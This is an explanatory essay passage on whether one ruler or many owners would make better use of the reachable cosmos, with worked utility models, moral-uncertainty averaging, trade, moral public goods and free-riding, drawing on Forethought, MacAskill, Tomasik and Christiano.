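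How much a ruler loses by staying home would then depend on how many kinds of life one star can support. Ten billion people free to live very differently might cover much of the landscape that human minds can reach. A population designed to agree with the ruler would cover far less. Minds very unlike human ones might cover most of the whole landscape, and some of them might need a galaxy's worth of matter. MacAskill doesn't claim that anyone should believe the view outright, and *The Saturation View* concedes that its implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept.

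### Better left empty

On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and on the strictest of them only suffering counts. A ruler who leaves the galaxies alone then prevents all the suffering that settlers might have caused or endured. The value at stake doesn't have to level off as the number of lives grows. Numbers can matter as much as they do to a total utilitarian, and leaving the galaxies empty is good because it prevents so many from suffering.

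How bad settlement looks depends on the weight of suffering. Suppose suffering counts m times as much as equally intense happiness. If a share q of a galaxy's resources creates suffering and the rest creates happiness, settling the galaxy is good on balance only if

(1 − q) > m·q,

which means that q must be less than 1/(1 + m). MacAskill's own estimate, after allowing for uncertainty about morality, is that bads should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. Settlement would then be worthwhile as long as less than 20% of the resources, or less than 9% at the higher weight, went to creating suffering. If m is a million, one part in a million is too much. If only suffering counts, any amount is too much.

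Concern about suffering also makes variety less attractive. *The Reified Referent*, an online response to the Saturation View, warns that valuing variety could encourage people to widen the gap between the best and worst experiences, sacrificing stability and perhaps tranquillity.

A suffering-focused ruler has reason to leave the empty galaxies empty and to guard them with police probes, because other civilisations might otherwise arrive and fill them with misery. The ruler's own small realm might also contain too much suffering. Common-sense utopia restores Earth to a natural paradise, but Tarsney and Thomas think it plausible that the average wild animal's life contains more suffering than happiness. Forethought tries to avoid this problem by specifying minimal animal suffering in its description of the utopia.

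People who want to leave nature untouched would also keep the galaxies empty, but for the galaxies' own sake. Forethought mentions environmentalist views on which settling other star systems might be a catastrophe, and the only good outcome might be to preserve most of the reachable universe forever. If each untouched galaxy is equally valuable, a ruler who uses only the Milky Way preserves all but one part in 20 billion of that value. Linear value then supports the opposite of the argument's conclusion.

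But this works only if wilderness keeps gaining value as it gets larger. More than 95% of the galaxies in the observable universe are beyond anyone's reach and will stay untouched whatever people do, so someone who just wants plenty of wilderness will have it even if the ruler shows no restraint.

It is also unclear how much ordinary environmental concern supports this view. Most of it is about forests, species and ecosystems, and a barren planet has none of these. Someone who loves living nature might even want people to spread forests to other worlds. People who hold suffering-focused views would oppose that, as would people who revere untouched rock.

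### When nobody knows which view is right

A person who is unsure about all this might try to average the different views. Forethought gives an example with three utilitarian views, each with a probability of one third. One has neither a ceiling nor a floor on value, one has both, and one has only a ceiling. With extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the view without limits and 0.8 on each of the others. The average is

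(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.533.

The 0.0001 is generous, since one star out of 10^22 would score 10^−22, but using the smaller number hardly changes the average.

It does change if we assume that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views. The views themselves don't require this assumption. Multiplying a view's numbers by any positive constant leaves its ranking of futures and gambles unchanged, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is hotter. To average the views, someone has to decide how large a unit on one is compared with a unit on another.

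Forethought considers several ways of doing this. One is to find what each pair of views has in common. Suffering counts the same way on the view without limits and the view with only a ceiling, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. That future scores −1 on the first and −10,000 on the second, so every number on the view without limits has to be multiplied by 10,000. Good futures count the same way on the two views with a ceiling, so the units of those two already match. Common-sense utopia is then worth 1 on the view without limits and 0.8 on the other two, while the best future is worth 10,000 on the view without limits and 1 on the other two. The different methods give the following results.

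| What the views have to agree on | Common-sense utopia's value, with the best future at 1 |
|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 |
| The gap between the worst future and the best | 0.40 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.40 |
| Whatever each pair of views has in common | 0.00026 |

With the pairwise method, the small utopia has nearly the same value on all three views. The views differ on how much better than that a future could be, and the view without limits dominates the average because it allows for far larger improvements.

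The choice of method can also reverse a decision. Forethought compares a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If the views are scaled to have the same gap in value between extinction and the best future, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction, because the dystopia is so terrible on the view with a ceiling and no floor. With the pairwise method, the ambitious plan is much better than the cautious one. If the views are instead scaled to have the same typical spread of values across possible futures, the cautious plan is only slightly better.

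Forethought rejects the methods that fix the value of the best or worst future, because their results depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who kept the value of the best future at 1 would then have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about projects of a known size. It seems absurd that discovering more galaxies should make the view that places the most value on galaxies almost irrelevant.

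Defenders of the small utopia can reply that linear value would matter most in worlds where people could create far more than they can in this one, perhaps even an infinite amount. If each view has a limited amount of influence to spread across all the worlds that might have been real, most of the linear view's influence should go to those worlds, leaving very little for this one.

The pairwise method also revives the original worry about gambles. If the invented 0.0001 is replaced with a figure based on the actual number of stars, the best future on the linear view is worth about 10^22 times as much as common-sense utopia. Someone who gave the linear view only a one-in-a-billion chance of being true would still have to rate the best future about 10^13 times as highly as common-sense utopia. A person who refuses to risk a paradise on 73 coin tosses may be just as unwilling to risk it on a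 moral theory they think is almost certainly false.

Like linear value, the view that only suffering counts has very high stakes. It agrees with total utilitarianism about how bad suffering is, so the pairwise method gives it enormous weight too, and it implies that the galaxies should stay empty. Someone split evenly between total utilitarianism and this view would favour settling a galaxy only if less than a third of its resources would go to creating suffering.

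## Would many holders of power use more of the cosmos than one?

The empty galaxies count against sole rule only if many holders of power would use more of them. They probably would, mainly because people who want little could trade distant galaxies to people who want a great deal. But most of those galaxies might go to uses of little value, and if the owners agreed to preserve the cosmos as wilderness, they could leave more of it empty than a selfish ruler would.

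### What trade adds

Suppose one person in a thousand would fill every reachable galaxy with flourishing people, and everyone else would be content with a comfortable life in the Milky Way. A ruler chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of these enthusiasts. If ten billion people own equal shares of the galaxies, ten million of them are enthusiasts, and they will certainly settle 0.1% of the total. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies settled, a guaranteed 0.1% is worth as much as a 0.1% chance of everything. Dividing up the galaxies therefore gains nothing on average unless the owners trade, or unless people who gain sole power are less likely than others to be enthusiasts.

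With trade, the enthusiasts could do far better. Each owner has about a trillion star systems, of which roughly 25 are in the Milky Way. The contented majority has no use for the distant ones, and the enthusiasts don't mind where their galaxies are. So the enthusiasts could trade all 250 million of their systems in the Milky Way for everything the majority owns outside it. Each member of the majority would get only about a fortieth of a star system, but would give up nothing they wanted. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggests that both sides of such a deal might get 99.99% of what they would want if they controlled everything.

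Besides location, people could trade based on timing and the type of resource. Forethought points out that some groups may want resources soon, to benefit people already alive, while others are happy to wait. Some may need rocky planets at the right distance from a star, while others can use any matter.

Attitudes to risk may matter most. Nobody can be sure that a distant galaxy is still unoccupied until a probe gets there. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is. An owner with a saturating curve, who is 63% satisfied with a single star system, would swap this chance of a whole galaxy for a guaranteed 0.7 of a system near home. An owner with logarithmic utility would want about 500,000 systems in exchange. An owner with linear utility values the chance at half a galaxy, or about 125 billion systems, and would gladly give either of the other owners what they want for it.

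Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) predicts that people with diminishing returns will trade away most of what they own to people who value each additional resource as much as the last. If that is right, most people wanting little won't much affect how much of the cosmos gets used, as long as somebody wants the galaxies and is free to buy them.

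A sole ruler closes this market by owning everything in it, so enthusiasts depend on the ruler's permission.

People could make the bargain earlier, while several groups still had a chance of winning. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik discusses egoists who want only one immortal copy of themselves, or perhaps five or ten as backups. Suppose a hundred of them have equal chances of gaining sole control. Each has a 1% chance of getting what they want if they fight, but is almost certain to get it if they agree that everyone gets a star whoever wins. They can also promise the remaining galaxies to anyone whose support they need. Tomasik compares this to buying insurance.

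However, the winner no longer needs insurance. Tomasik warns that a compromise is much harder to make work once one group controls everything unopposed. Some contenders would also refuse to bargain at all. For example, someone who values a brain by the square of its size would value an even chance of using all the matter in the universe for one brain twice as much as a guarantee of half of it. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

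### Rivals who all want more

The enthusiasts in the example did so well because nobody else wanted the distant galaxies. In reality, they might have to bid against collectors, builders of shrines and people who want endless copies of themselves. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear wants as among people in general. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, then about one in a hundred bidders would be too. Trade with the contented majority would raise the altruists' share of the cosmos from 0.1% to about 1%, and the other bidders would get the rest.

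Trade between the rivals would probably add little. If two people own a galaxy each, trade can at most double what each of them gets, and only if some use of matter is almost ideal for both. To gain a hundredfold, a hundred owners would need a single use almost ideal for all of them.

People with similar values may even find it harder to trade. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both think worship is important, but they worship different gods, and no ceremony can honour both. Either of them could more easily reach a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

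### Things that everyone wants a little

People whose strongest wants conflict may still share a weaker one. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1962 that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that he benefited equally from its relief no matter who paid for it. He thought people might all be willing to contribute if everyone else did. Christiano calls something like this a moral public good, meaning a thing that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it.

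Christiano's online post *Moral public goods* describes an imaginary kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about their own. A noble who gives away a dollar therefore gets only one cent's worth of satisfaction. But if a tax makes every noble give a dollar, each gets ten dollars' worth of satisfaction, so all of them may vote for the tax even though none would donate on their own.

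Forethought applies the same idea to the cosmos. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + 5 × 10^−12·g,

where x is what they spend on basics, such as food, shelter and luxuries, and y is what they spend on copies of themselves. The last term, g, is what everybody together spends on a good that they all value, such as new civilisations full of joy and adventure. Nobody values anyone else's basics or copies. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

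Where the money goes depends on how much one more dollar adds in each use. A dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls as x rises. A dollar always adds 0.025 when spent on copies and 5 × 10^−12 when spent on the shared good.

A sole ruler buys basics until another dollar of them adds only 0.025. This happens when √x is 20, so the ruler spends $400 on basics. After that, copies are always the better buy. The ruler values them five billion times as much as the shared good, and so spends nothing on the shared good.

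If ten billion people split the money equally, each has $10,000. If they act separately, each faces the same choice as the ruler did, and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies. Across the population, that comes to $4 trillion on basics, $96 trillion on copies, and still nothing on the shared good.

If the same people agree to act together, each dollar that one person gives to the shared good is matched by a dollar from each of the others. Together, these dollars add 10 billion × 5 × 10^−12, or 0.05, to each person's utility. That is twice what a dollar of copies adds, so nobody buys copies any more. People also stop buying basics sooner, at the point where another dollar of basics adds 0.05. This happens when √x is 10, so each person spends $100 on basics and gives $9,900 to the shared good.

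| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion owners, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion owners, together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Acting together raises each owner's utility from 260 to 505, even though they are as selfish as before and have given up 99% of their money.

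The result depends heavily on the number of owners. With slightly fewer than five billion, the shared good would get nothing, and with slightly more it would get nearly everything. Forethought thinks people might value their private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as a shared good, and considers a ratio of a few billion somewhat plausible. If the ratio were a thousand, a million owners would be more than enough. But a ruling council of ten would give resources to the shared good only if its members valued it more than a tenth as much as their own copies.

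Some readers of Christiano's post doubted that people's altruism works like this. One thought the nobles were suspiciously well chosen, because they were just generous enough to support the tax but never generous enough to make a gift. Another argued that people who wanted to end poverty for its own sake would try harder to coordinate, so their donations must have more to do with looking good, even if only to themselves. Someone who gives for that reason might be satisfied with one generous act, and would have no reason to devote resources to civilisations in ten billion galaxies.

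### If the owners want little for themselves

In all three versions of Forethought's model, people spend all the money. The ruler wants endless copies and so leaves nothing unused. The model therefore shows how sharing power could lead to better uses of the cosmos, but not whether it would prevent waste caused by limited wants.

To test that, suppose people have no interest in copies and divide 10^22 star systems between themselves and the shared good. Their selfish wants follow one of the five utility functions used earlier for rulers. They also have the same weak but unlimited goodwill toward the shared good, at five trillionths per system. The table shows how many systems they keep for themselves in total.

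| Selfish wants | One ruler | Ten billion owners, separately | Ten billion owners, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap at ten systems | 10 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Saturating, with k at one system | 26 | 260 billion | 30 billion |
| Logarithm | 200 billion | A fifth of all systems | 190 billion |
| Square root | Everything | Everything | 1 trillion |
| Straight line | Everything | Everything | Everything |

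If each person's selfish wants have a hard cap, one ruler leaves more for the shared good than ten billion owners do, because one person's wants take fewer resources to satisfy. Forethought gives the general rule. If each person wants one unit of resources for themselves, a ruler with B units leaves B − 1 for the shared good. N people acting together with the same B units leave only B − N, unless N is so large that the shared good is the better use of resources from the start.

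The number of people holding power could matter a great deal on Earth. If each person in the $100 trillion world wanted $10,000, ten billion people would use all of it, while a sole ruler would leave almost all of it unused. The number hardly matters across the reachable universe, because 100 billion systems are one part in 100 billion of the total.

Ownership without cooperation can be worse than sole rule. With the logarithm, each of the ten billion owners keeps 200 billion systems before giving any away, just as the ruler does, so together they keep a fifth of the cosmos. Cooperation makes the largest difference with the square root, where it turns a cosmos used entirely for selfish ends into one used almost entirely for the shared good. With the straight line, cooperation would need more than 200 billion people to have this effect, so even ten billion are too few.

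If a ruler's selfish wants are limited and their goodwill is unlimited, replacing them with ten billion similar people gains nothing. The case for many owners is much stronger when a ruler might have no goodwill, or goodwill that ten billion happy people would satisfy. Such a ruler would leave the galaxies empty, but ten billion owners would probably include some who want more, and they could buy out the rest.

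Neither the number of owners nor their ability to cooperate matters if people devote a fixed share of their resources to the shared good. Someone who always gives 5% doesn't give more when each dollar achieves ten billion times as much. Forethought thinks this matches how people behave today, since they rarely give a much larger share of their income when they learn that charities are more effective than they thought. A person might act this way if their budget were a compromise between selfish and moral motives. On these assumptions, a ruler and a population with the same habits would both put 95% of the cosmos to private use.

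### Getting everyone to pay

Even when every owner prefers the cooperative outcome, each would rather keep their own money and let the others pay. Economists call this free-riding. Forethought hoped that superintelligent AI would let people solve this problem with voluntary contracts, but came to doubt that it would.

The obvious contract takes effect only if everyone signs. This prevents free-riding, but a single refusal blocks the deal, and someone might refuse because they are irrational or because the organisers misjudged their wishes.

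A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign can survive some refusals, but it gives each person more reason not to sign. Suppose a thousand people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. If 900 of them sign and pay a dollar each, the result is worth $9 to each of the thousand, so a signer gains $8 and a free-rider gains $9. A person gains by signing only if the contract would otherwise fall one signature short. Forethought calculates that in equilibrium each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract takes effect about a third of the time.

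Larger populations can do better or much worse. With 100 million people who value a dollar of the shared good at a tenth of a cent, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at a thousandth of a cent, the contract succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, although each signer would gain about $900 for a dollar.

Advanced technology could make free-riding easier. Someone who expected to be offered such a contract could alter their own mind so that they no longer cared about the shared good. The organisers would then have no reason to include them, and other people would fund what they used to want. But everyone has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, nobody will fund the shared good.

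Forethought therefore prefers taxation, with power spread widely and a government that can make people pay for what they vote for. In the model, the tax would be 99%, and every owner would support it. But a government strong enough to collect it from every galaxy would also be an attractive target for a takeover, which could bring back the sole ruler.

Distance makes taxation harder as well. Most settlers would be too far away to ever send anything back. Tomasik estimates that even within the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, a central assembly would need 110 million years to gather its members and announce one set of decisions. The inhabitants of a distant galaxy might also destroy any inspectors sent to check on them.

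Tomasik suggests settling the matter before the first probes leave. The parties could divide the galaxies among themselves, or load every probe with the same agreed plan. With a common plan, nobody could take more than their share. Either way, the parties would have to agree early, perhaps before they had thought much about what they wanted.

Bargaining early may have advantages because, as Forethought notes, people are easier to satisfy before they are rich. In the model, someone with less than $400 wants only basics, and might give up a claim to distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life. Once they have $10,000, they want copies, and no amount would satisfy them.

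Forethought also describes how a sole ruler could behave like one of many owners, an idea Wiblin attributes to Tom Davidson. If the universe is large enough, it may contain vast numbers of other decision-makers who reason much as the ruler does. The ruler can't affect them, but choosing the shared good is evidence that many of them choose it too. Some philosophers think people should act on evidence of this kind. A ruler who agreed would contribute to the shared good if the choice were evidence about enough others who valued it. Such a ruler couldn't free-ride, because holding back would be evidence that the others held back too.

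This would remove much of the advantage of having many owners. But it works only if the ruler accepts an unusual theory of decision-making, and Forethought's researchers disagree about how large the effect would be. It also wouldn't sway a ruler who doesn't care about the shared good at all, because it only multiplies the concern a ruler already has.

### When people agree to leave the galaxies empty

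Cooperation can also make things worse, because the good that everyone values may be worth little. Forethought mentions that people might work together to preserve large parts of space as wilderness, which it counts as having no value, or to punish wrongdoers excessively, which is worse than nothing. It regards private consumption as slightly good, so in these cases the outcome would be better if people failed to cooperate and used their resources for private consumption instead.

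The arithmetic stays the same if the shared good in the model is untouched wilderness instead of flourishing civilisations. Ten billion owners who each care five billion times as much about their own copies as about wilderness would agree to leave 99% of the cosmos alone. A sole ruler with the same wants would fill the cosmos with copies. Many holders of power would then use far less of the cosmos than one, although anyone who thinks untouched galaxies are valuable in themselves would regard this as a success.

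Forethought doesn't expect such cases to outweigh the benefits of cooperation, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. A more likely problem may be that people cooperate with too narrow a group. Suppose a nationalist values a dollar spent on their nation a hundred times as much as a dollar spent on something that all ten billion people value. If there are a billion fellow nationalists, a joint project with them is worth ten times as much to the nationalist as a joint project with everybody. Several nations might then fill the galaxies with their own people, which would use the matter but might be far from the best use of it.

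Groups that can bargain can also threaten each other with outcomes the other side hates, and carrying out even a few of these threats could destroy much of the future's value.

A majority could also outlaw the use of other galaxies. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill gives the example of a blissful state of mind that total utilitarians value above everything else, but the rest of society makes illegal. A ban on leaving the Milky Way would be just as easy to pass if most voters had no use for other galaxies, since they would lose nothing. The ten million enthusiasts from the first example would have only one vote in a thousand. They could get around the ban only if the law let them pay the others for an exemption.

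How people share power therefore matters as much as how many of them have it. If each person owns part of the cosmos and can do as they like with it, a majority can't stop an enthusiast from settling their own part, but nobody can make free-riders help pay for settlement either. A government that can tax everyone to build flourishing civilisations can probably also forbid people from building them.

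A majority's ban might at least be easier to reverse than a ruler's. Its opponents could campaign, offer trades and wait for opinion to change, while the subjects of an immortal ruler would have to change that one person's mind. Even if reversing the majority's ban took a million years, almost none of the endowment would be lost. But a majority that controlled superintelligent AI could also make its law permanent, as a ruler could, and then having had a vote would not help the enthusiasts.
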